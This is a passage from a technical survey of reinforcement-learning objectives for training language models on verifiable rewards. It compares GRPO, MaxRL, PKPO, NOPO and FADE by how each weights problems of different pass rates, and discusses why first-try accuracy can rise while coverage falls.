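| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, by GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that never received a reward for a correct answer improved on MATH almost as much as one trained by GRPO, and it kept the base model's pass@256. Training on correct responses alone lowered pass@256 on MATH by nearly six points. The AIME differences at pass@256 are less reliable, since that test has 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. The comparison with GRPO is also not fully controlled, because only GRPO had a KL penalty.

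By the formula above, ∇p equals both p · s₊ and −(1 − p) · s₋, so training on only the correct responses has the same expected gradient as training on only the wrong ones. The first is REINFORCE with a baseline of 0, and the second is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1. The weighted version is equivalent to using a baseline of about 0.91. In expectation, all three updates point in the same direction, toward a higher pass rate. The differences in their results must come from the noise of finite samples and from details such as clipping and multiple updates per batch.

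Zhu and colleagues explain the differences by looking at single tokens. Suppose the policy gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and samples the first. If the response is correct, the update raises the first token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.3 and 0.1, even if those tokens would also have led to a correct answer. If the response is wrong, the update lowers the first token's logit and raises the other two in the same proportions, so the more probable alternative gains more.

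This is accurate for a single update, but the two kinds of training have equal effects when averaged over everything the policy might sample. The remaining difference probably comes from sampling noise. On a problem the policy already solves, training on correct responses keeps pushing it towards whichever solutions it happened to draw, which makes it more likely to draw them again, while training on wrong responses makes almost no updates. Consistent with this, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, fell quickly in training on correct responses and stayed close to the base model's in training on wrong ones.

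When the policy never solves a problem, training on its wrong responses pushes probability away from each failure without indicating where it should go. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of training on wrong responses alone, but not with the weighted version. They worked mainly with Qwen models that were already strong at mathematics.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only the correct or only the wrong responses raised the reward, but less than training on both. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on either alone made reasoning worse. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on only correct responses led the model to guess answers without working them out, and training on only wrong ones led it to produce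 garbled text. When they varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best results came from giving correct responses half the weight of wrong ones, which is much closer to equal weighting than one tenth.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026) address the all-wrong groups in the latest follow-up, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They study checks such as a short list of public unit tests, which can prove a program wrong but not right. Their method, NOPO, learns only from rejected responses. It multiplies each group's update by the share of responses that passed, so an all-wrong group has no effect. It also weakens the update from a rejected response once that response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. NOPO worked better than plain training on wrong responses.

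On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, NOPO raised a four-billion-parameter model's pass@512 from 51.1% to 67.0%, while GRPO lowered it to 48.5%. On the first try, however, GRPO reached 37.2%, compared with 26.9% for NOPO and 25.0% for the base model. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, NOPO's first-try accuracy was slightly below the base model's. GRPO therefore had clearly higher expected correctness in these experiments, even though the tests accepted some wrong programs. Learning from failures alone suits a user who can draw many samples and pick out a good one.

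The kind of wrong answer a model learns from may also matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses give a much stronger signal than random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

### When a final-answer reward is enough to teach the steps

Even a group with a good mix of right and wrong responses may carry little information about which steps were responsible for the result. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies this problem in a simplified model of reasoning. The policy writes a chain of S steps, picking one operation from a fixed list at each step. It already knows how to carry out each operation but has to learn which one to use at each step. The verifier checks only the final output, and training uses only accepted responses.

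Their central quantity is the task-advantage ratio of an operation at a given step:

ρ = P(accepted | the policy picks it) / P(accepted | the policy picks something else).

They prove that the expected update raises the probability of the operation if ρ is above 1 and lowers it if ρ is below 1. For example, suppose the policy picks the operation half the time, and succeeds in 30% of the responses with it and 10% of those without it. Then ρ = 3, and the operation appears in 75% of the accepted responses, so imitating them moves its probability from 50% towards 75%. The operation's logical correctness matters only through its effect on the chance of acceptance.

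The positive result assumes that at every step the correct operation has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed α > 0, and every other operation has a ratio below 1. This must hold for all policies that are at least as likely as the initial one to pick the correct operations. Training then reaches any desired success rate below 1 with high probability, and the number of updates grows only with the square of the chain's length, apart from a logarithmic factor. More updates are needed when α is smaller or the initial policy is less likely to pick the correct operations. A natural case is when each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by some factor, say 0.5. The correct operation's ratio is then at least 2, however long the chain is.

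Parity problems show how this can fail. The input is a row of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. The policy decides, number by number, which ones to include. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so getting one choice right helps only if all the others are right too. For a policy that starts by choosing at random, α is 1/2^(d−1), or about two in a million for a row of 20, and the number of updates needed grows exponentially with d. The pass rate stays near 0.5, so almost no group is all right or all wrong. A filter for medium difficulty would therefore keep these problems, even though their gradients are almost entirely noise.

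Training can also settle on a wrong method. In the second example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the policy writes two more digits. The verifier accepts 1, 1 after either prompt, and also 2, 2 after the prompt 1. Always writing 1 therefore succeeds every time, while always writing 2 succeeds half the time. Let p₀ be the initial probability of writing 1 at each step. A response that starts with 1 succeeds with probability p₀, and one that starts with 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p₀)/2. These probabilities are equal at p₀ = 1/3. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a policy starting above this value reaches 100% success, and one starting below it gets stuck at 50%, even with unlimited samples.

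This trap depends on how training weights the prompts. In the proof, the update weights accepted responses by how often the policy produces them, so a weak policy learns mostly from the prompt on which the inferior method works. If each prompt supplied the same number of accepted responses, at least half of them would read 1, 1, and the policy would escape from any starting point. This would require many samples on the prompt the policy rarely solves.

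Barzilai and colleagues think that exponential cases like parity are unlikely in practice, because a wrong step usually makes a correct answer less likely. That is plausible for mathematics and code, but nobody has measured task-advantage ratios in a large model. Their theory also assumes a fixed set of operations, so it covers learning to combine skills but not learning new ones.

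## How common algorithms reweight the pass rate

Under expected correctness, raising a pass rate by 0.01 is worth the same whether the policy almost always solves the problem or almost never does. Most algorithms in use depart from this, often because their designers wanted to reduce noise. Davis and Recht worked out what several of them maximise on average. In each case it is the average over prompts of

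h(p(x)),

where h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. By the chain rule, the gradient for one prompt is h′(p) · ∇p. The derivative w(p) = h′(p) is therefore the weight that a prompt with pass rate p gets in the update. Expected correctness has h(p) = p, so all its weights are 1.

### Four transforms and their weights

REINFORCE, with or without a baseline, and RLOO both follow ∇p on average, so they have h = p and w = 1.

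GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a very large group. The average gradient then becomes ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of h(p) = 2 arcsin √p.

Some algorithms average the scores of the correct responses and ignore the wrong ones. The earlier formula ∇p = p · s₊ gives this average as s₊ = ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p. So h = log p and w = 1/p, as long as the group contains at least one correct response.

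For pass@k, differentiating 1 − (1 − p)^k gives k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p. The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that k − 1 of the attempts all fail, which is the only case where success on the remaining attempt changes the result.

| Algorithm | h(p) | w(p) | w at p = 0.02 | w at p = 0.5 | w at p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, RLOO | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 7.1 | 2 | 7.1 |
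| Average over correct responses | log p | 1/p | 50 | 2 | 1.02 |
| Pass@8 | 1 − (1 − p)^8 | 8(1 − p)^7 | 6.9 | 0.06 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

Doubling every weight in a row has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, so the ratios within a row matter most. A problem with a pass rate of 0.02 has 3.6 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.5 under GRPO, 25 times under log p and 111 times under pass@8. Of the four, only GRPO's weight rises again as the pass rate approaches 1, and it gives a problem with a pass rate of 0.98 the same weight as one with a pass rate of 0.02.

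These weights multiply ∇p, which already contains the factor p(1 − p) and is therefore small for very hard problems. The contrast between right and wrong responses is multiplied by both the weight and p(1 − p). Under expected correctness, the combined multiplier is 0.02 at a pass rate of 0.02 and 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5. Under GRPO, the two values are 0.14 and 0.5, so the easier problem still has the larger multiplier. Under log p, they are 0.98 and 0.5, so the harder problem has the larger one.

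Real groups are small, which changes the weights. Davis and Recht give an exact formula for a group of N responses:

w(p) = Σ d(s) · C(N − 1, s) · p^s · (1 − p)^(N−1−s), summed over s from 0 to N − 1.

Here s is the number of correct responses among the other N − 1, and d(s) is how much higher a response's advantage would be if it were correct than if it were wrong. For GRPO with groups of 16, the formula gives a weight of 3.6 at a pass rate of 0.02, which is about half the idealised value, and 1.9 at a pass rate of 0.5. The weight cannot exceed √15, about 3.9.

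A developer can also start from a chosen h and use the formula in reverse, setting d(s) to h′(s/(N − 1)). For a smooth h, the resulting objective gets closer to h as the group grows. If h is a polynomial of degree N or less, some choice of d(s) matches it exactly. This includes pass@k whenever k is at most N. A group of fixed size can only approximate log p, because the weight h′(p) it requires grows without limit as p approaches zero.

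### Training for pass@k

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives an unbiased estimate of the pass@k gradient from n responses, for any k up to n.

Their method, PKPO, considers every set of k responses that one could draw from the n. In the version they used for their experiments, a correct response earns credit from a set only if it is the sole correct response there, because otherwise the set would have succeeded without it. If c of the n responses are correct, each correct one gets the reward

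C(n − c, k − 1)/C(n, k),

and each wrong one gets 0. With n = 8 and k = 4, a single correct response gets 0.5. If there are two, each gets 0.29, and if there are four, each gets 0.06. With six or more, every set that includes a correct response includes another one, so the group has no effect on the update.

An earlier method covered only the case k = n, where a group contributes only if exactly one response is correct. Averaging over many smaller sets of responses uses more of the data. Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B on the MATH benchmark with 16 responses per problem. Training for pass@8 gave a pass@16 of 48.4%, compared with 44.8% for the earlier method, which targets pass@16 directly. A noisy estimate of the right objective can therefore do worse than a less noisy estimate of a similar one.

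Ordinary training for pass@1 gave the same model a pass@1 of 22.2% and a pass@16 of 42.6%. Training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 to 20.7% and raised pass@16 by nearly six percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same tradeoff, losing 2.5 points at pass@1 and gaining five at pass@16.

The trade-off did not appear on harder problems. Walder and Karkhanis also trained both models on the easy part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles that was still difficult for models of this size. Gemma's pass@1 on held-out puzzles was 2.0% after ordinary training and 26.7% after training for pass@8. It solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once during ordinary training and 84% during training for pass@8.

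Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to better exploration. The weights alone do not fully explain it. When nearly every pass rate is close to zero, pass@8 gives nearly every problem a weight of about 8, which amounts to a larger step in the same direction. The two objectives diverge once the policy has learned some of the puzzles, because pass@8 then shifts weight to the unsolved ones while ordinary training continues to improve on those it has learned.

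The value of k can also change during a run. In one experiment, Walder and Karkhanis trained for pass@8 during the first 1,500 steps and for pass@1 afterwards. The final model matched an ordinarily trained model at pass@1 and beat it at every larger k they measured.

### Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning

Averaging over correct responses leads to log p, and in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) argue that training should have used this objective from the start. Most supervised learning maximises the log-likelihood of a dataset, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed data. Here the event to predict is that the policy's response to a prompt is correct, which has probability p(x), so maximum likelihood means maximising the average of log p(x).

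Their method, MaxRL, rests on a standard series for the logarithm:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Each (1 − p)^k equals 1 − pass@k, so taking the gradient of each term gives

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + ….

Expected correctness keeps only the first term of the series for the log-likelihood. It is therefore a first-order approximation, accurate for problems that the policy nearly always solves and poor for those it rarely solves. The corresponding series for the weights is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, which adds up to 1/p.

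The basic estimator adds up the scores of the correct responses and divides by the number of correct responses, K, where REINFORCE divides by the total number, N. A group with no correct response contributes nothing. Since this happens with probability (1 − p)^N, the average gradient is

(1 − (1 − p)^N) · ∇ log p,

and this equals the first N terms of the series exactly.

The practical version also subtracts a baseline, so the advantage of a response is (r − r̄)/r̄, where r̄ is the group's average reward. In the earlier group of eight with two correct responses, each correct one gets +3 and each wrong one −1, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. The practical version drops groups in which every response is wrong, baseline included. This removes one term from the series, so with N responses it covers the first N − 1 terms.

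A larger group makes the gradient estimate less noisy under both REINFORCE and MaxRL, but under MaxRL it also changes the objective by adding terms to it. Problem C, with a pass rate of 0.01, has a MaxRL weight of 14 in groups of 16 and 72 in groups of 128, and the weight approaches 100 as the group grows. Under REINFORCE its weight is 1 at any group size. GRPO's weights also change with group size, but they approach those of the objective 2 arcsin √p. Two MaxRL runs with different group sizes therefore differ in both noise and objective, which makes it harder to say why the larger group does better.

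### The MaxRL experiments

Tajwar and colleagues began with a task where they could also maximise the likelihood exactly. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, by sampling classes and rewarding the correct one. Each image has one correct label, so maximising the likelihood exactly is ordinary cross-entropy training. With 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL nearly matched cross-entropy training. GRPO improved with more samples but still did worse. REINFORCE hardly learned, with pass rates still below 0.003 after 1,500 steps.

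Some of REINFORCE's failure may be due to too small a step size. An untrained classifier has a pass rate of about 0.001 on every image, so at first the log-likelihood gives every image a weight of around 1,000, which is equivalent to raising the learning rate. The team tried learning rates up to ten times the one they settled on, far short of a factor of 1,000. They also note that REINFORCE may have failed because they trained the classifier from scratch.

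The second task was to find a path through a maze on a 17 × 17 grid. The model had three million parameters and was trained on a million different mazes. After 9,000 steps, RLOO with 128 responses per maze was worse than MaxRL with four, and GRPO with 128 was worse than MaxRL with 16. The first result is surprising because MaxRL's weight with four responses is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)², which is at most 3. If the weights are the whole explanation, a modest difference in weight must compound over thousands of steps.

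For the third task, the team trained a language model with 360 million parameters for 50 epochs on GSM8K. The table gives results in per cent for this task and for a longer maze run, both with 128 responses per prompt. PKPO's training objective was pass@16.

| Method | Maze pass@1 | Maze pass@16 | Maze pass@256 | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@16 | GSM8K pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | – | – | – | 27.5 | 38.8 | 48.5 |
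| GRPO | 39.6 | 41.3 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 53.6 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 92.2 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 60.3 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, MaxRL achieved a higher pass@1 than RLOO, which targets pass@1, and a higher pass@16 than PKPO, which targets pass@16. Following a measure's gradient is therefore not always the best way to raise it in a limited run. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that combining many pass@k terms makes better use of the signal, but they leave the explanation to future work. However, RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about ten passes over the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about thirty.

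The largest experiments used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics problems and 16 responses per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1 on four benchmarks. At large k, it beat both GRPO and the base model in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage.

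Such a verifier is often unavailable when a model is in use, so majority voting may be the more practical test. On BeyondAIME, a hard competition benchmark, majority voting over 4,096 responses from the 4-billion-parameter model gave 14% for MaxRL and 7% for both GRPO and the base model. On MATH-500, the figures were 74.0% for MaxRL, 72.4% for GRPO and 69.8% for the base model.

The team also counted how many of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 each model solved at least once in 4,096 attempts. MaxRL solved 27, and GRPO and the base model solved 23 each. MaxRL was the only model to solve three of the problems, but it produced just 15 correct responses to them in more than 12,000 attempts. At success rates this low, another round of sampling could change the count.

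MaxRL also did better than training on h = √p, leading by about 20 points at pass@2048 on GSM8K. The weight for √p, 1/(2√p), grows like GRPO's on very hard problems but does not rise again as p approaches 1, so GRPO's extra weight on nearly solved problems cannot fully explain MaxRL's advantage over GRPO. MaxRL's derivation assumes a binary reward, and a later method, TailRL, extends the approach to graded rewards.

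### Advantage shaping as a choice of objective

Many variants of GRPO began as rules of thumb for adjusting advantages, a practice known as advantage shaping. In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) show that these rules also amount to choosing an h, which they call a surrogate reward. They reached this result independently of Davis and Recht and applied it to more algorithms.

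Suppose an algorithm multiplies the average score of the correct responses by a(p) and subtracts the average score of the wrong ones multiplied by b(p). For large groups, its weight is

w(p) = a(p)/p + b(p)/(1 − p).

For RLOO, both a and b are p(1 − p), so w = (1 − p) + p = 1. A developer can turn a chosen h into an algorithm by using the advantage h′(r̄) · (r − r̄). With h = log p, this is exactly the MaxRL advantage. The change takes about one line in existing GRPO code.

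One rule they analyse multiplies GRPO's advantages by 1 − r̄, the share of wrong responses. Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a similar feature, since its training sampled problems in proportion to their failure rate. The resulting objective is

h(p) = arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)), with w(p) = √((1 − p)/p).

Its weight is 7 at a pass rate of 0.02, 1 at 0.5 and 0.14 at 0.98, so it no longer rises near 1. Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret the second term of h as a regulariser, a term that discourages overfitting, because it is largest at a pass rate of 0.5. They also show that h is an increasing function of pass@2, so the same objective can be described as either regularising pass@1 or maximising pass@2.

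Some of these objectives do not always increase with the pass rate. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also consider adding λ times the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) to GRPO's objective. Once λ is above about 1.5, raising the pass rate can lower the score, and with a large enough λ the best pass rate is below 1. This deliberately leaves some errors in place, in the hope that the model will generalise better.

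All these results assume large groups and one update per batch of responses, and they ignore clipping. With few responses per group, as in GRPO with groups of 16, r̄ is a noisy estimate of p, so the actual weights can be quite different from those the formula gives.

### Changing the weights during training

The best weights may also depend on the model and the stage of training. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems, using many different weightings. They varied the emphasis on hard problems by multiplying the contrast between right and wrong responses by p(1 − p)^α. Dividing this by p(1 − p) gives a weight of (1 − p)^(α−1), which is proportional to the weight for pass@α. So α = 1 corresponds to expected correctness, and α = 2 to pass@2.

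The smaller model did best with α = 2, which raised pass@k by about 5% compared with GRPO. The larger model did better with α = 1. Decugis and colleagues explain this as a balance between signal and noise. Very hard problems give noisy gradients because correct responses to them are rare. If problems of every difficulty were equally informative, the best multiplier would be proportional to p(1 − p), which corresponds to α = 1. Extra emphasis on hard problems helps only if the model learns enough from them to make up for the noise. They calculate that, at an average pass rate of 0.5, α = 3 is justified only if hard problems carry at least 2.25 times the average signal.

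The FADE method adjusts α during training. It sets α to 3(1 − p̄)/(2p̄), where p̄ is a moving average of the pass rate, and keeps the result between 1 and 3. α is therefore 3 at an average pass rate of 0.3, 1.5 at 0.5, and 1 from 0.6 upwards. In effect, FADE starts near pass@3 and moves towards pass@1, much as Walder and Karkhanis moved from pass@8 to pass@1.

FADE also increases the weight of wrong responses when the policy's entropy falls below a target. In Thrampoulidis and colleagues' formula, doubling that weight at α = 1 changes w from 1 to 1 + p, which gives more weight to problems the policy already solves. This suits late training, when the aim is to make success reliable. Decugis and colleagues found that the same emphasis early in training gave fast progress that did not last.

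FADE reached its best pass@1 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting for the smaller model and 2,000 steps earlier for the larger one. It also had the best results at every value of k on LiveCodeBench. Removing either of its two adjustments reduced diversity.

### Is any transform better than expected correctness?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the identity, h = p. With a single prompt, every increasing h defines the same problem. With many prompts and a sufficiently expressive model, every increasing h has the same solution, a pass rate of 1 on every prompt. They compare choosing h to choosing between logistic loss and hinge loss, two standard ways to train a classifier that give similar results with enough data. Neither loss is best for every task, and they expect that no h is either.

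Tajwar and colleagues consider likelihood the principled objective and expected reward a workaround, adopted because people could not differentiate through sampling. Davis and Recht had already argued that log p is a maximum likelihood objective in the usual sense only when a prompt has a single correct response. With many correct responses, maximizing it is closer to classification with several correct labels. Tajwar and colleagues avoid this objection by treating correctness as the observed event.

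The sum of log p(x) over the training problems is the logarithm of the probability that the policy would solve all of them with one attempt each. For problems A, B and C, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, that probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0045. Doubling the pass rate on C would double it, while solving A every time would raise it by only 11%. But a user with one question cares about the average pass rate rather than a perfect score on the whole set. The usual argument that log-likelihood gives well-calibrated probabilities is not much help here either, because the ideal pass rate is 1 on every solvable problem. The case for log p therefore has to rest mainly on how well training with it works.

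The choice of h matters when the policy cannot reach a pass rate of 1 everywhere. Suppose a small model can either specialise, with pass rates of 0.99 and 0.01 on two problems, or spread its ability, with 0.85 and 0.10. The average of h over the two problems is then:

| h | Pass rates 0.99 and 0.01 | Pass rates 0.85 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| 2 arcsin √p (GRPO) | 1.571 | 1.495 |
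| log p | −2.31 | −1.23 |
| Pass@8 | 0.539 | 0.785 |

The specialist scores higher under expected correctness and GRPO, while the other policy scores higher under log p and pass@8. GRPO gives extra weight to hard problems, but the specialist still scores higher under it because it also gives extra weight to the last few percentage points of pass rate on an almost solved problem.

Limited training time has a similar effect, even for a model that could eventually solve everything. Take a single problem whose pass rate depends on one adjustable number θ through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and let θ follow the exact gradient of h. The time needed for each half of the journey from 0.01 to 0.99, in arbitrary units, is:

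| h | From 0.01 to 0.5 | From 0.5 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 108 | 108 |
| 2 arcsin √p (GRPO) | 20 | 20 |
| log p | 5.6 | 103 |
| Pass@8 | 39 | more than 10¹⁴ |

A higher learning rate shortens both times in a row by the same factor, so the useful comparison is between the columns. Training on log p quickly raises the pass rate on a hard problem to 0.5, and most of the training time is then needed to raise it further. With pass@8, the pass rate barely rises after it reaches 0.5. All four objectives have the same optimum, but they will produce different policies if a run ends early.

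In a real model, problems also share parameters, so an update that helps one can harm another. Decugis and colleagues cite work by Barakat and colleagues in which the updates for pass@1 and pass@k push the policy in opposite directions. This can happen only when the gradients of different problems conflict, because the two updates point the same way on any single problem.

Davis and Recht are therefore right about the optimum, but real training runs have many prompts, limited capacity and a fixed budget. The MaxRL results show that the choice of h can then make a large difference, at least for models of up to four billion parameters, but they do not show that log p is always best. Decugis and colleagues' larger model learned best from problems of medium difficulty, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues cite a study by Khatri and colleagues in which RLOO was competitive with GRPO. So far, the evidence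 favors Davis and Recht's expectation that the best choice varies with the task over the view that likelihood is generally best.

### The same debate in semantic parsing

Researchers in semantic parsing, the task of translating sentences into programs that a computer can run, had faced this choice before. Their datasets often gave the correct result for each sentence but not the program that produces it, so the program was hidden, as a model's reasoning is in RLVR. One approach was to maximise the expected reward, which is p, the total probability of all programs that return the correct result. Another was to maximise the log marginal likelihood, which is log p.

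*From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) connected expected correctness with marginal likelihood. For a single sentence, their gradients differ only by the factor 1/p, so marginal likelihood gives more weight to sentences that the parser usually gets wrong. The paper also addressed spurious programs, which return the correct result by accident. If the parser finds a spurious program first, both objectives reinforce it in proportion to its probability, and it can crowd out the right one. The paper's remedy combined a more random search with an update that spreads probability more evenly over all the programs that return the correct result. No choice of h does this, because h changes how much each sentence counts, not how credit is divided among its successful programs.

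Tajwar and colleagues also point out that sampling until a response succeeds and then training on it is a version of expectation-maximisation, a classical method for fitting models with hidden variables. Here the hidden variable is the successful reasoning. A hard problem can require very many samples before one succeeds, so MaxRL fixes the number in advance and optimises a truncated objective instead.

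## Why first-try accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Two models can have the same expected correctness but very different coverage. Suppose one model has a pass rate of 0.5 on every problem in a set, while another has a pass rate of 1 on half the problems and 0 on the rest. Both have an expected correctness of 0.5. With eight attempts per problem, the first model solves 99.6% of the problems on average, while the second solves 50%.

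Training can raise a model's pass rate on some problems while lowering it on others. Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 0.5 on every problem, and training raises the rate to 1 on 60% of them and lowers it to 0 on the rest. Expected correctness then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while pass@8 falls from 0.996 to 0.6. Several studies report a milder version of this effect in real models. Researchers disagree about its cause and about whether it means that RLVR teaches nothing new.

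### The optimum loses no coverage

The objective itself does not cause coverage to fall. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of success on every prompt by e^(1/β), which raises every pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. On a single prompt, pass@k rises with the pass rate, so coverage cannot fall. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, concludes that the drop in coverage must come from training on finite samples.

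In real training, prompts also share parameters, and a run stops long before the optimum, so the result depends on which problems the policy learns first and how learning them affects its performance on the rest.

### The study that opened the debate

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with the models they started from, giving both many attempts at each problem. The problems covered mathematics, programming and questions with images. The mathematics experiments mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and versions that another team had trained with GRPO, rewarding only correctness.

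The trained models did better on the first try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points in pass@128. In one of the team's own runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A histogram for the 7-billion-parameter model on Minerva shows that after training, more problems had a pass rate near 1, fewer had a low but nonzero rate, and more had no success at all, which resembles the move from the even pattern to the split one.

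Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, although this test covered only two problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the first half of the conclusion. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each problem at least once in 64 random samples. However, its average pass rate on them was already 0.235, so they were not far beyond its ability.

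In tests by Yue and colleagues, simple remedies did not close the coverage gap between the trained model and its base model. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 increased pass@k only slightly, and six different algorithms gave similar results. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, which makes its output more random, still left its coverage below the base model's. However, a model trained to imitate responses from DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than its base model at every k tested.

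### How small groups miss rare solutions

When the pass rate is 0.01, a group of eight responses contains a correct one only 8% of the time. GRPO makes no update from an all-wrong group, but updates on other problems still change the shared parameters. According to Zhou, these updates can make the rare correct response even less likely before training can reinforce it.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics three times with GRPO. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. A modified method draws eight responses to each problem from the starting model. If none is correct, it replaces the GRPO update on that problem with a KL penalty towards the starting model. With this method, pass@1 rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%.

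GRPO lost less than one point of coverage in this experiment, so the result is better evidence that the protection helps than that GRPO greatly reduces coverage. Zhou reports far larger losses on problems with rare successes, but the counts are hard to reconcile because they show an average of 654 lost problems in that subset and 201 among all problems.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, study rare solutions to problems that the policy can also solve in a more common way. Let p be the pass rate and τ the part of it that comes from the rare solutions. The probability that a group of N responses is mixed, and so produces an update, but contains none of the rare solutions is

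(1 − τ)^N − (p − τ)^N − (1 − p)^N.

The first term is the probability that no response is a rare solution. The other two subtract the probabilities that all the responses are common correct solutions and that all are wrong. For p = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the probability of an update that misses the rare solutions is 48% with groups of 2, 84% with groups of 8, 52% with groups of 32 and 8% with groups of 128. It is highest for intermediate sizes because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include a rare solution. An update that misses the rare solutions raises the probability of the correct responses in the group, which can lower the probability of the rare ones.

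Training runs with Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. The results below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Groups of eight, a common choice, lost the most coverage. Groups of two ended with higher coverage than the base model, and with pass@1 only three points lower than groups of 32. Training on correctness therefore does not always reduce coverage, even with plain GRPO.

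The F-GRPO method multiplies each advantage by (1 − r̄)^γ, where r̄ is the share of correct responses in the group and γ is usually 0.5. This makes updates smaller on problems the policy usually solves. With groups of eight, it raised pass@1 to 38.6% and pass@256 to 70.3%. Much of the gain seems to come from smaller steps, since GRPO with a correspondingly lower learning rate reached 37.8% and 69.2%. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO raised pass@256 to 72.0%. Yue and colleagues had found that a KL penalty lowered coverage, so the penalty's effect appears to depend on the set-up.

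A problem still counts as solved if a common solution works, so missing a rare one does not by itself reduce coverage. Coverage can fall when another problem needs the rare method. Plyusov and colleagues also trained models on mazes with only one correct path, and pass@k still dropped early in training. Because no maze had alternative solutions to lose, the drop must have come from training on some mazes hurting performance on others.

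### Habits that carry over to other problems

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how first-try accuracy can rise while coverage falls. In its simplified model, the policy first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training on a problem makes the policy favour strategies that work there, and this preference spreads to other problems that the policy represents in a similar way.

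Suppose algebra works on most of the training problems, but one test problem requires checking cases. If the base model checks cases 5% of the time and succeeds whenever it does, its pass@256 on that problem is almost 1. If training shifts the model towards algebra, so that it checks cases only 0.1% of the time, pass@256 falls to 0.23. The same shift raises coverage when a hard problem needs the strategy that training favours.

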